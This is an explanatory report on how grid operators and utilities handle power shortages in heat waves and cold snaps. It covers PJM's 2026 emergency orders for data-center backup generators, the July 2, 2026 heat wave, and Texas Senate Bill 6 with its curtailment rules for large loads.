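# Electricity for AI data centers and households during heat waves, droughts and shortages

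## How a power shortage is handled and who loses supply

AI data centers are large buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. They draw electricity day and night, and the biggest use as much as a mid-sized city. They share a grid with nearby households, and their needs conflict on a few days a year, usually very hot or very cold ones, when power plants cannot meet everyone's demand. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, then decides how much demand to cut, and local utilities mostly decide which customers lose power.

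People hold four main views on how to handle a power shortage. Some want data centers' power cut before households'. Others think a utility owes every customer the same service. A third group would pay data centers to reduce their demand, and a fourth would refuse new data centers where power is already short. Each view depends on claims about what happens in a shortage.

### Supply, demand and reserves

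A grid stores very little electricity. Batteries and pumped-water reservoirs can help for some hours, but generators must produce almost exactly what customers are using, second by second. Operators track this balance by the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 cycles a second in North America and falls when demand exceeds supply. If it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortage and can black out a whole region. PJM's emergency manual (2026) says plants disconnect at 57.5 cycles a second. PJM is the largest US grid operator. It serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and supplies the data centers of northern Virginia.

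Too much supply is also a problem. On July 22, 2026, a fault on a Virginia transmission line caused many data centers to switch to backup power at once. Mark Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that about 3,000 megawatts of demand vanished and the grid's frequency jumped. A grid operator that wants data centers to disconnect therefore also has to consider how quickly they do so.

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which electricity flows, and equals 1,000 kilowatts. Peak demand is the highest rate a grid's customers reach together. In Texas it was about 86,000 MW in 2024, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a 2025 law on very large customers. Operators or utilities prepare by paying for capacity, meaning generation or demand reduction that will be available at the peak. They usually aim to limit shortfalls to no more than one day in ten years, which engineers write as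 a loss-of-load expectation of 0.1 days a year.

Reserves are the spare capacity a grid operator keeps available on the day itself. PJM's synchronized reserve is already running in step with the grid and can respond within ten minutes. Its primary reserve includes that capacity plus plants standing ready to start within ten minutes, and a slower layer takes up to thirty. The ten-minute reserves must at least cover the largest single loss the grid could suffer, such as its biggest power plant. Without them, one plant failure could start a grid collapse, so the operator begins emergency measures to protect reserves before anyone loses power.

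### What heat, drought and cold do

Heat raises demand for electricity and reduces how much the grid can supply. Air conditioners run harder and for longer. Gas turbines produce less because hot air is thinner, steam plants have more trouble shedding their waste heat, and transmission lines sag as they warm, so operators have to limit the current in them.

Texas came close to outages this way on September 6, 2023. The Associated Press reported in Fortune that demand surged in the heat, wind and solar output fell short, and the grid's frequency dropped. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, declared a second-level emergency for about an hour. Thomas Overbye, an engineering professor at Texas A&M University, said such a drop usually means a large plant has gone offline, and pointed out that owners tend to put off maintenance during a long hot summer. His explanation is plausible,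 but ERCOT had not confirmed a cause. The next day, ERCOT asked Texans to conserve power for the eleventh time since June 20.

Drought reduces the water available to hydroelectric dams and to some other power plants that need it for cooling. Extreme cold raises heating demand and can freeze wells, pipes and power plant equipment. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 cut power to millions of people for days, and hundreds died.

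### The emergency sequence

North American operators rate the severity of a shortage with a three-level energy emergency alert (EEA). At level 1, the operator has committed all its available resources and worries about keeping its reserves. At level 2, it asks or orders customers to use less power. At level 3, it can no longer hold the minimum reserve, and load shedding is under way or imminent. Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting firm load, the demand that a grid is obliged to serve except in an emergency.

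PJM's manual gives the fullest public account of the steps. The main ones, in their usual order, are these:

| Step | What PJM does | EEA level |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity Advisory, typically 3–5 days ahead | Considers recalling plants and lines from maintenance; warns neighboring grids | None |
| Alerts, a day or more ahead | Tells plant and line owners to put off risky tests and repairs | 1 |
| Demand response | Orders enrolled customers to reduce demand on 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice | 1, then 2 |
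| Maximum generation and imports | Runs plants above their normal limits; recalls exports; buys emergency power | 2 |
| Deploy all resources, if a sudden loss threatens the grid | Orders every available plant to full output at once | 2 |
| Backup generation, if a federal order allows it | Has data centers switch to their own generators within 15 minutes | 3 begins |
| Voltage reduction | Has utilities lower local voltage, generally by 5% | 2 or 3 |
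| Load shedding | Orders utilities to disconnect customers within 5 minutes | 3 |

PJM calls on customers in its demand response program to draw less power from the grid before it runs its plants at maximum output. Customers sign up for the program and are paid, and those who have taken a capacity payment must cut their demand when PJM calls. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) divides participants into two groups. The emergency group is made up of on-site generators whose permits let them run only once level 2 is in force, and the pre-emergency group covers everyone else. PJM called both groups on July 2 and 3, 2026.

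PJM has no fixed step for public appeals, but it advises utilities to consider them from the emergency demand response step onward. Its dispatchers can rearrange or skip steps, and in a sudden failure they would have to. The Midwest's operator, MISO, uses a similar sequence. Entergy's *MISO Operating Procedures* (2022) puts demand programs, emergency purchases and public appeals together at level 2 and rolling outages at level 3.

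Some of the steps taken late in a shortage provide little relief. In PJM's recent tests, voltage reduction lowered demand by 0.7%. On a grid carrying 150,000 MW, that would be about 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one large power plant.

PJM added the backup generation step on June 24, 2026. The step depends on an emergency order from the US Department of Energy that lets the generators run, known as a 202(c) order after a section of the Federal Power Act. PJM would use the step only after exhausting all other generation and demand response. The American Public Power Association described its purpose as avoiding outages for residential and other retail customers. If the order is in place and the generators work, data centers leave the grid before households do.

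### How utilities choose whom to disconnect

When all of that fails, PJM works out which of its zones are short and by how much, and orders the utilities there to disconnect that much demand. It is not allowed to black out customers in one zone merely because another zone lacks capacity.

In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT assigns each transmission operator a share of the required power cuts based on its peak demand in the previous year. In 2021, the share was 25.89% for CenterPoint, the Houston utility, and 0.52% for the small city utility of Bryan, according to figures in the files of the Public Utility Commission of Texas. An order to shed 1,000 MW would therefore have required CenterPoint to cut about 259 MW and Bryan about 5 MW. Local utilities then choose which customers lose power. ERCOT cannot see whom they choose and has no authority over the choice.

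The utility cuts power by opening switches on feeders, the local distribution lines that each serve a neighborhood or a few streets, rather than by choosing individual customers. After a set time, it restores one group of feeders and disconnects the next. PJM tells the public to expect 15 minutes to an hour without power. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Load Shed* (2024) gives outage lengths of 10 to 30 minutes for smaller Texas operators and an hour or more for larger ones.

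Many feeders are left out of the rotating outages. PJM requires utilities to give priority to hospitals, police and fire stations, emergency call centers, wastewater plants and telecommunications, as well as the gas facilities and substations that the grid needs to keep running. PJM's examples do not include data centers. Because each switch controls a whole feeder, a house on the same feeder as a hospital also keeps its power.

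Utilities also reserve some feeders for automatic disconnection. If grid frequency falls sharply, relays cut these lines within moments as a last defense against collapse. Bryan Texas Utilities reserves at least 25% of its load for this, as ERCOT's rules require, and normally leaves those lines out of rolling outages.

The circuits available for rotation can be a small part of the system. BPUB's *Rotating Outages*, from the public utility in Brownsville, Texas, divides its circuits roughly into thirds: critical, automatic, and available for rotation. The last third typically serves homes and small businesses. If each third also carries a third of the load and the utility has to shed 10% of its demand, each feeder in the rotation is off for 30% of the time, or 18 minutes in every hour. At 20% it is off for 36 minutes. At 33% every feeder in the rotation is off continuously, so the same homes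 stay dark until the emergency ends. AEP Texas' *Load Shed Information* similarly warns that in an extreme emergency the company may be unable to rotate outages without endangering the grid. It also says the company cannot tell individual customers beforehand whether, when or for how long they will lose power.

### Whether data centers are in the rotation

A small data center in an office district may be on an ordinary feeder and lose power along with its neighbors. A large one usually has its own substation or takes power straight from the high-voltage transmission network, so switching off neighborhood feeders doesn't cut its supply. A utility can still disconnect such a site, but doing so requires a separate plan and the equipment to carry it out.

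Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires utilities to have a way to curtail, during load shedding, transmission-voltage customers that connected after December 31, 2025. The rule does not cover data centers that connected by that date, and it exempts critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, one aim was to make large customers "share the load shed obligation" and so protect households from outages. That wording suggests that large customers had not been sharing it, or at least not reliably, although the analysis does not say so directly.

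The same law gives ERCOT a separate power to use earlier, once it has called on nearly all its paid services. ERCOT may then have utilities order large customers, generally new or expanded sites above 75 MW, to run their backup generators or cut their power use. This applies only to sites whose backup generators can carry at least half of their demand. The law exempts no one from emissions limits.

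It is less clear who would lose power in Virginia. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, was asked how it would divide curtailment between customer classes, and specifically how it would curtail data centers. It replied that it has an obligation to serve all customers. This could mean either that data centers would be cut in turn like other customers or that Dominion has no special plan for them. PJM's rules don't settle the matter because they let utilities choose which circuits to cut. The new backup generation step doesn't settle it either, and applies only when a federal order is in place.

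### Three decisions at three distances

The minutes before an outage are the last point at which anyone allocates scarce power. Two earlier decisions shape what happens then.

Decisions about which large customers may connect to the grid are made years before a shortage. In Texas, a customer above a size threshold must now pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls its site, make a financial commitment, and disclose whether it is making a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to drop this one. These rules filter out speculative projects but don't ration power among serious ones. Virginia's General Assembly rejected a bill that would have gone further by giving state regulators the power to authorize large users' connections, Real Radio 804 reported.

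Regulators and markets decide who pays months before a shortage. In late November 2025, Virginia's regulators approved a separate rate category for the largest users, which makes it easier for Dominion to charge data centers differently (Camacho, 2025, *Virginia to treat data centers differently on the grid*). Capacity payments are also set in advance, and they determine how many plants and how much demand response will be available during a heat wave.

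When a shortage is minutes away, operators and utilities decide who loses power, and price plays almost no part. A household that has firm service and has paid every bill can lose power while a data center on firm service stays on, or the reverse, depending on which switches the utility opens. Much of the public argument confuses these decisions with decisions about what customers pay. Charging data centers more does not exempt any household from rotating outages, though it may be fair and may pay for new plants.

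### A 1,000 MW shortfall

Suppose a grid is 1,000 MW short for four hours on a hot evening. Assume that each megawatt supplies 250 homes, that the feeders in the rotation serve only homes, and that each outage lasts one hour.

If the utilities rotate household outages, 250,000 homes are without power at any moment. Over the four hours, each of four groups loses power for one hour, which affects a million homes in total.

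If data centers instead reduce their grid demand by 1,000 MW, for example by 100 MW at each of ten sites, no home loses power. In both cases, the grid delivers 4,000 megawatt-hours less than customers wanted. If the ten sites have working generators, their computers keep running, and the main drawbacks are fuel use and exhaust. Otherwise, computing stops. Comparing that loss with a million household outages requires an estimate of what an interruption costs each customer, known as the value of lost load.

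The number of homes that must lose power depends on how much each one draws. At 250 homes per MW, each home draws 4 kilowatts, which is reasonable for a house with its air conditioning running. Real Radio 804's comparison of 51,000 MW of data center requests with 12.75 million homes uses the same ratio. Averaged over a year, an American home uses closer to 1.2 kilowatts. If the homes in the example drew 2 kilowatts each, the utilities would have to black out 500,000 at a time to save the same 1,000 MW.

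The swap also depends on how much power the data centers are drawing, where they are, and how quickly they can switch to their generators. A 100 MW site running at 60 MW can free up only 60 MW, and a site behind a congested transmission line may not help the area that is short. PJM gives utilities five minutes to disconnect customers and data centers fifteen minutes to move to their generators, so neighborhoods could still lose power first if a power plant fails without warning.

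## What happened on the largest US grid in the heat waves of 2026

The US Energy Department first gave PJM the authority to move data centers onto their own generators during a winter storm in January 2026, and granted it again in May, July, September and October. PJM came close to using this authority on the evening of July 2, but relied instead on customers it pays to reduce their demand. Some data centers ran diesel generators as part of this paid program. PJM got through that heat wave without blacking out any customers. Public debate often confuses the emergency authority with the paid program.

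### The January storm

Winter Storm Fern brought extreme cold to much of the country in late January. On January 22, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued a letter about using backup generators in emergencies, and PJM then applied for permission to use them. Wright granted it on the evening of January 26 in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026). The permission was due to end on January 31, but the department extended it to February 2, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Fortune's *over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026) reported that ERCOT and Duke Energy, a large utility in the Southeast, received similar permission.

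Wright relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary require the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity when demand rises suddenly or when power, plants or lines run short. In *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*, Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, said secretaries had generally used the section to let generators run as much as they could in a heat wave or cold snap, free of the usual pollution rules. The longest example in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) involved two coal-fired units in Virginia, which operated under renewed orders from June 2017 to March 2019. The January orders applied the section to generators that customers own and keep for their own use.

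PJM did not use its new authority during the January storm. Backup generators ran in Florida in February under three further emergency orders, according to an Energy Department statement in Certrec's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026). Nobody has a full count of the diesel generators that ran in Virginia during the January storm. The state's environmental regulator said owners do not have to report running them, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*.

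### What the orders allow

The January, May and July orders share most of their wording. Each authorizes PJM, working with the utilities that own the wires, to direct backup generation, including batteries and diesel engines, at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. PJM chooses whether to use this authority, but once it does, the owners must run their equipment. The orders do not give PJM a general right to cut data centers off, because a data center without backup generation has nothing for PJM to call on.

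The orders define "last resort" by alert level. PJM may call on the data centers' generators just before it declares a level 3 emergency, which the Department of Energy equates with interrupting firm load, or after level 3 has begun. The order therefore does not require PJM to use these generators before neighborhoods lose power. In its May application, PJM said it would first use all its other tools except voltage reduction and the services that steady the grid's frequency, according to the department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026).

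The orders exempt backup generators that serve a critical need, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centers, military sites, water treatment plants and gas pipelines. Within a day of directing any generators to run, PJM must send the department a list of them. Owners cannot count the generators as capacity because of the order, but the parties may seek to recover their costs through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power.

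Two July headlines misstated these terms in opposite ways. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) presented a permission given to PJM as an instruction to data centers. The headline of *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (Kenney, 2026) ended "But Data Centers Get Priority", although the order gives PJM a way to take data centers off the grid before households lose power.

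When a data center runs on its own generators, it stops drawing power from the grid, which leaves more for homes and other users. Headlines about power being "diverted" to homes are also misleading, because the generators usually supply only the data center and send nothing to the grid, as Fortune explains. Running them helps only when supply is short, and cannot restore electricity to a house whose power line has come down in a storm.

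Wright said that backup generators across the country could produce 35 GW. Much less is available to PJM from data centers. By October 15, about 11 GW of data center demand was connected to its grid, according to EconoTimes' *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026). If those data centers had together been drawing the full 11 GW and had switched entirely to their own generators, PJM would have gained that amount.

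### Early heat in May

The next emergency came in spring, when PJM normally has power to spare. Temperatures reached the nineties Fahrenheit in mid-May, while about 40 GW of power plants were out of service for maintenance. PJM recalled what plants and lines it could from maintenance, but still expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the May 18 peak. It applied for the backup generation authority on May 17, and the department granted it the next day for use through May 20.

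PJM called on paid demand response in only part of its territory, and only from the pre-emergency group. On May 18, customers around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's area reduced demand from mid-afternoon until 9 p.m. On May 19, PJM called on the same areas from 2 p.m. until 9:30 p.m. and added a small zone belonging to the utility AEP, according to PJM's record of the two days.

PJM gave two reasons for the May 18 call in a statement reproduced by PA Environment Daily (2026). Transmission lines into those areas were congested, and some power plants could run for only a limited number of hours, which PJM wanted to save for the hotter days ahead. So PJM sometimes calls on demand response well before the region as a whole runs out of power.

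### July 2, hour by hour

A larger heat wave reached PJM at the end of June. PJM recalled plants from maintenance and asked for two emergency orders, which the department issued on June 30. One renewed the backup generation authority, and the other let power plants run beyond the limits in their environmental permits.

Only the second was used. Baker and Helm (2026), in *DOE 202c Emergency Order Specified Resources*, report that 94 generating units, with a combined capacity of about 3.25 GW, ran past their permit limits for a total of 1,107 hours. These units were at power plants, so their operation under an emergency order does not show whether data centers were forced onto backup power.

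July 2 was the hottest day. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) lists when PJM called on its demand response customers, grouped by how much notice they receive.

| Time on July 2 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | PJM notifies the 120-minute customers, to start at 1:30 p.m. |
| 12:30 p.m. | PJM notifies the 60-minute customers, also to start at 1:30 p.m. |
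| 3:45 p.m. | PJM notifies the 30-minute customers in its eastern zones, to start at 4:15 p.m. |
| 4:45 p.m. | PJM notifies the 30-minute customers in its western zones, to start at 5:15 p.m. |
| 5:00 p.m. | PJM calls on the emergency group, to start between 5:30 and 7:00 p.m. |
| 5:36 p.m. | PJM orders all available resources into use around Baltimore, Washington and in Dominion's area |
| 5:55 p.m. | Metered demand peaks at 162,713 MW |
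| 8:30 p.m. | The order to use all available resources ends |
| 9:00–9:30 p.m. | PJM releases its demand response customers |

Demand was high, and PJM had also lost a lot of supply. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that 18,363 MW of generation was out of service at the peak. The usual figure for the season is 12,800 MW. Some generators failed just as demand neared its peak, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), written for ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of PJM's territory. At the usual level of outages, PJM would have had about 5,500 MW more supply, nearly as much as it expected from demand response.

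The shortage was worst around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory, which includes the data centers of northern Virginia. Transmission limits restricted how much power could flow in, so a spare plant in Illinois was of little use there. PJM's order at 5:36 p.m. therefore covered only these areas. Demand response customers there had to reduce their demand immediately, without their usual notice.

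That evening, PJM warned data centers and other large users in the same areas to be ready to switch to their backup generators within 15 minutes, but it never ordered them to switch. The next day, the Department of Energy extended the permission in *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), writing that conditions had "nearly compelled" PJM to give that order. The phrase draws on PJM's application for more time. PJM had a reason to stress how close it had come, but the 15-minute warning and the local emergency order support its account.

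The danger continued after total demand peaked. Solar output falls in the evening while air conditioners are still running, so other power plants have to produce more. Engineers track this with net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. On July 2, net load was 148,990 MW when total demand peaked and later peaked at 153,498 MW. A data center that could reduce its demand only until 6 p.m. would have missed some of the hours when PJM most needed the reduction.

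### Whether July 2 set a record

Metered demand on PJM's grid peaked at 162,713 MW on July 2, below the record of 165,563 MW set in August 2006. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*, had reported that morning that the 2006 record might fall. PJM estimates that demand would have averaged 168,158 MW between 5 and 6 p.m. if customers had not been paid to reduce their use, and it calls this figure an all-time record. The estimate was preliminary when PJM announced it, and Micek (2026) noted that PJM would need 60 days to confirm it.

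The higher figure, 168,158 MW, is the better guide to how much electricity customers wanted to use, but it overstates what power plants and lines carried that day by more than 5,000 MW. The lower figure shows what the grid had to deliver.

The size of the demand response is also uncertain. PJM put it at about 6,113 MW on July 2 and 5,037 MW on July 3, based on the reductions that the companies managing the program told it to expect. Readings from customers' meters were not due until late August and September. S&P Global reported that in summer 2025 customers delivered only 67% of what they had promised, after years above 90%. At 67%, the July 2 reduction would have been about 4,100 MW.

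### July 3 and the diesel smoke in Ashburn

PJM acted sooner on July 3. It gave the first notices at 11 a.m., had all its pre-emergency customers reducing demand by 1:30 p.m., and called on the emergency group at 2 p.m., three hours earlier than the day before. Demand peaked at about 159,400 MW, with 18,071 MW of generation out of service.

PJM kept its customers supplied partly by sending less power to other regions, including the Midwest. During the heat wave, it cut about 4,000 megawatt-hours of firm exports and 22,500 megawatt-hours of exports that it had not guaranteed. For part of July 3 and 4, it imported more power than it exported.

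On July 3, dark smoke rose from a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn, Virginia, according to *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026) by Business Insider, whose reporters saw a video and photographs. Digital Realty said it had turned on its diesel generators as part of PJM's program to reduce peak demand. The smoke is evidence that at least one data center left the grid partly or wholly during the heat wave, but PJM had not used its emergency authority to make it do so.

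Under both the paid program and the emergency orders, a data center runs its generators and takes less power from the grid. Customers choose to join the paid program, but the emergency orders apply to any large site with eligible backup generation, whether or not it joined the program, and provide no capacity payment.

Data centers make up about 5% of the customers in PJM's demand response programs, according to Business Insider. If they also account for 5% of the megawatts, they would have provided about 250 MW of the reduction that PJM expected on July 3. The heat wave shows that demand response can help a grid through a very bad day, but it is weak evidence that data centers can provide that help on a large scale.

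PJM has paid for demand response for many years. A spokesman said it had also used the program during the January storm and the May heat, according to The Daily Signal's *Operator Warns of Record Power Demand as Heat Continues*.

### The rest of the summer

For a second heat wave in mid-July, the department combined the two kinds of permission in one order, in force from July 14 to 21. Demand peaked at 159,021 MW on July 15, nearly as high as on July 3. Outages peaked at 17,707 MW, again well above normal. Yet PJM went no further than alert level 1, and *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) lists no call for demand response.

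This was partly luck. Wildfire smoke reduced solar output but also kept temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the forecast, so people needed less air conditioning. PJM had enough power to send a steady 6 GW to the Midwest's grid operator, Hanson reported. So two days with similar demand can strain a grid very differently, depending on which plants fail, where power is needed and how much neighboring grids can spare.

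In late July, the department gave the same authority over backup generation to the Southwest Power Pool, whose grid runs from Montana to Louisiana. About a week earlier, some 3,000 MW of data center demand had suddenly left PJM's grid in Virginia. Hoplamazian counted six such authorizations for the two operators since May, including extensions. Both operators said they had not used the authority.

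The Department of Energy issued PJM's next order on September 1, again allowing it to direct backup generators as a last resort. Hot weather from August 31 to September 4 and from September 15 to 18 led PJM to call on demand response in selected areas. PJM (2026) said the hours just after sunset were difficult in both periods. Some plants had power available, but congested lines kept it from reaching Washington, Maryland and Virginia. PJM used the emergency orders to keep plants running beyond their normal limits, but has not announced using its authority to direct backup generators in September or since.

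### Losing the mild seasons

Owners of power plants and transmission lines do most of their maintenance in spring and fall, when people need little heating or cooling. In October 2026, that work left PJM with little spare supply at a level of demand it could easily have met in July. PJM (2026) forecast peaks of about 102,000 MW for October 12 and 104,000 MW for October 13, with about 70,000 MW of generation scheduled to be out of service. It issued its first Capacity Advisory, the early warning that its members had endorsed in June.

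PJM's July outage percentages imply a total fleet of about 183,000 MW. With 70,000 MW out, roughly 113,000 MW would be left to meet a peak of 104,000 MW. The remaining 9,000 MW would have to cover reserves and unexpected failures, and on July 2 failures alone took out about twice that much. This estimate is rough because it leaves out imports and assumes wind and solar farms can always run at full output. But it shows why a warm October day can be dangerous even when demand is more than a third below the summer peak.

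The warm spell lasted longer than PJM had first planned for. PJM extended its alert through October 14, called on demand response and recalled some equipment from maintenance. According to PJM's *Operations Update* (2026), a new emergency order let it run plants past their permit limits and, if necessary, direct data centers onto backup generation. Trujillo (2026) reported in *PJM, DOE Declare Energy Grid Emergency Amid Record-Breaking Warm Temperatures* that the order was still active on October 14. By October 15, PJM had used demand response on nine days in 2026.

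David Souder, who runs PJM's system operations, attributes part of the change to data centers. In *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (2026), he writes that they account for most of the new demand and that they use power steadily. Household demand falls when the weather is mild, but a data center needs nearly as much power in October as in July. As data centers take up more of the grid's supply, owners have fewer weeks in which they can safely shut plants down for repairs. PJM can recall a plant from maintenance to get through a warm week, but the owner then has to finish the work before winter or wait until spring.

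## The case for cutting data centers before households

Supporters of a curtail-first rule want some or all data centers to use less grid power before other customers do. They often point to the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when millions of households lost power while some industrial sites kept theirs, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Travis Kavulla, who runs regulatory affairs at the power company NRG, told Utility Dive in 2025 that a new Texas law could prevent a repeat and should stop large customers from "drinking the milkshake of all other Texas power customers".

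Proponents argue that households face physical danger when the power fails in extreme heat, while most data centers have backup generation and can keep working without the grid. They also argue that new large loads caused the shortage, and that a utility can cut power to one large site faster than to thousands of homes.

### How well the premises hold up

The danger to households is the strongest of these arguments, because heat can kill people who lose their air conditioning. The danger grows with the length of the outage. Most households can get through half an hour without power, but many Texans in 2021 went without it for days.

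Cutting power to data centers can shorten rotating outages. At a utility like the one in Brownsville, about a third of the load is available for these outages. If the utility has to shed 30% of its demand, each feeder in the rotation is off for 54 minutes of every hour. If data centers outside the rotation supply a third of that cut, each feeder is off for 36 minutes.

The same premise would justify cutting any customer whose outage endangers nobody, such as an office tower or a cement works. Data centers stand out because they are large and often have their own connection to the grid.

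The evidence on backup generation is weaker. Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy, estimated in 2025 that up to half of the 35 GW of data center capacity it expected in Texas by 2030 could provide some emergency support. That upper limit includes sites that could give only partial help. A data center may also have generators but lack the fuel or permits to run them through a long heat wave.

In 2021, cold disabled wells and power plants in Texas, so the claim that new large loads caused the shortage does not apply there. It applies only partly to PJM on July 2, 2026. Data centers account for most of PJM's new demand, but about 5,500 MW more generation than usual was also out of service that day.

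For Texas, the claim is mainly a forecast. By May 2026, large customers had asked to connect about 438 GW, 89% of it for data centers (Butler 2026, *ERCOT Operations*). But ERCOT's peak demand record from August 2023 still stood in June 2026. Some experts expect developers to abandon 80% to 90% of the data centers proposed across the United States, partly because developers file requests for the same project with several utilities.

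The case is weakest on speed because PJM gives data centers three times as long to switch to their generators as it gives utilities to disconnect neighborhoods. Texas allows thirty minutes for the data centers it regulates most strictly. A breaker can disconnect a large site immediately, but a grid can become unstable when too much demand disappears at once, as happened in Virginia in July 2026. That month, Texas regulators voted unanimously for standards meant to keep data centers online and avoid cascading outages (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*).

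Cutting power to one large site is simple. A single instruction to a 100 MW data center can keep about 25,000 homes from losing power at peak hours. This works best when operators can see a shortage coming hours ahead.

### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas has the best-known law of this kind. Senate Bill 6 passed the state Senate 31–0 and the House 103–25, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025. Senator Phil King, who wrote the bill, said it might become a model for the country, according to The Texas Tribune's *Bill that gives Texas increased oversight of largest energy users* (2025).

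The law that the Texas Legislature enacted sets up four ways to reduce large customers' demand, which differ in whom they cover and when they apply. It is more complicated than the "kill switch" for customers above 75 MW that news reports often describe.

| Measure | Customers covered | When it applies | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generation order | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose generators can carry at least half of their demand | After ERCOT has used its market services, except those that steady frequency | None specified |
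| Curtailment during load shedding | Transmission-voltage customers connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities | During firm load shedding | None specified |
| Conditions on co-location | New customers above 75 MW that share a connection with an existing power plant | During an actual or expected emergency, on terms the commission sets | None, under the commission's rule |
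| Voluntary program | Customers of at least 75 MW that win a contract | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Set by competition |

The load-shedding clause contains no 75 MW threshold, although Utility Dive's account of the law applied one. The clause also doesn't require utilities to cut data centers before households, because it applies at the same stage when neighborhoods lose power. The utility must confer with the customer where feasible, but it still decides how to divide the cuts, so it could black out homes first and still comply with the law.

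The backup generation order comes closer to a curtail-first rule. ERCOT must set a threshold, before or during an energy emergency, at which it can warn these sites that an order may follow. Butler says the order is meant to avoid load shedding. ERCOT must count such a cut as firm load shedding when it adjusts market prices, so that prices still reflect the shortage.

Because the order applies only to data centers whose generators can carry at least half of the site's demand, a developer could escape it by buying fewer generators, which would leave the site less able to help in a shortage. For example, a 200 MW data center with 100 MW of generators that cannot send power to the grid is subject to the order, but one with 90 MW is not. Inside Climate News reported a similar worry among some analysts that developers might build data centers just below the 75 MW threshold.

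Customers covered by the order must tell their utility about their backup generation, and the utility must pass this on to ERCOT. In its March 2026 draft of the detailed rule, the commission asked for each generator's fuel, any limit on its running hours, and the time it needs to reach full output (Boldt 2026, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). ERCOT needs these details to know how much backup power it can count on, because a generator that has used most of its permitted hours is of little help on the fourth day of a heat wave.

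Data center developers had lobbied for 24 hours' notice before ERCOT could cut their grid power. The law guarantees that much notice only in the voluntary program. Customers that win a contract must keep their demand reduced until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely bring them back. The program excludes any customer that already reduces its demand when wholesale prices rise or that sells ERCOT another reliability service. Kavulla expected the mandatory measures to relieve the grid in extreme weather but was unsure how many data centers would volunteer.

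### Who gives the order and who opens the switch

ERCOT relies on utilities to curtail data centers. It must go through a utility to order a data center to use backup generation, and during load shedding the utilities choose which customers to disconnect, as in any rotating outage. Before a new transmission-voltage customer connects, its utility must also ensure that any equipment needed to curtail it is in place.

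In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which writes the rules, asked lawmakers to clarify its authority to set reliability requirements for large computing sites directly, rather than only through utilities, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers*. The request suggests that the commission is not sure its current authority would survive a challenge.

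### The Goodnight wind farm case

The commission has gone furthest with co-located data centers, which share a connection with an existing power plant. Such a plant may have supplied households for years, and any power the data center takes no longer reaches them. S.B. 6 therefore requires ERCOT to study these arrangements and lets the commission set conditions on them. The law exempts plants that registered with a large customer from the start, and plants whose majority owner was already the customer's parent company on January 1, 2025.

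The first big dispute concerned Goodnight, a 265.5 MW wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. In April 2026 the commission voted 5–0 to let one data center share the wind farm's connection. Regulators indicated that the data center's electric service could stop with an hour's notice or less in an emergency, according to E&E News' *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*. The developer, Crusoe Energy Systems, had also applied to add a second data center of 260 MW, in partnership with Google. Together the two data centers would use about twice the power the wind farm can produce.

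The applicants objected to cutting power to both data centers. They argued that shutting down the first would offset all the power the wind farm had withdrawn from the grid, and that curtailing the second would count the wind farm twice. ERCOT replied that this reasoning would let a developer pair a huge data center with a token generator and shield most of the data center's demand from cuts in an emergency.

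The commission agreed with ERCOT on July 24, 2026, in Docket 59220. The order does not cap curtailment at the capacity of the paired generator, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. ERCOT can require the two data centers to cut a combined 525.5 MW, although the wind farm's capacity is only 265.5 MW.

The commission's reason was that both data centers share the wind farm's grid connection. If the wind farm is running at full output and only the first data center shuts down, the second uses 260 MW, leaving 5.5 MW for the grid. If both shut down, the grid gets the full 265.5 MW, as it did before either was built.

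The applicants' objection still has some merit, because if Crusoe had connected the second data center somewhere else, it would also have drawn 260 MW from the grid, but without facing this condition. The commission answered a related complaint, that sudden shutdowns damage servers and lose data, by treating the risk as one that developers accept in return for a faster connection. That argument relies on developers' consent, so the commission doesn't have to prove that data centers caused the shortage.

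The second data center must be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes, and its breakers must open if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The order bars the data center from paid demand response, as Utility Dive's *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026) reports. Ensign, the customer that plans to run the site, said the ban would deprive ERCOT of demand it could control during shortages, but the commission disagreed.

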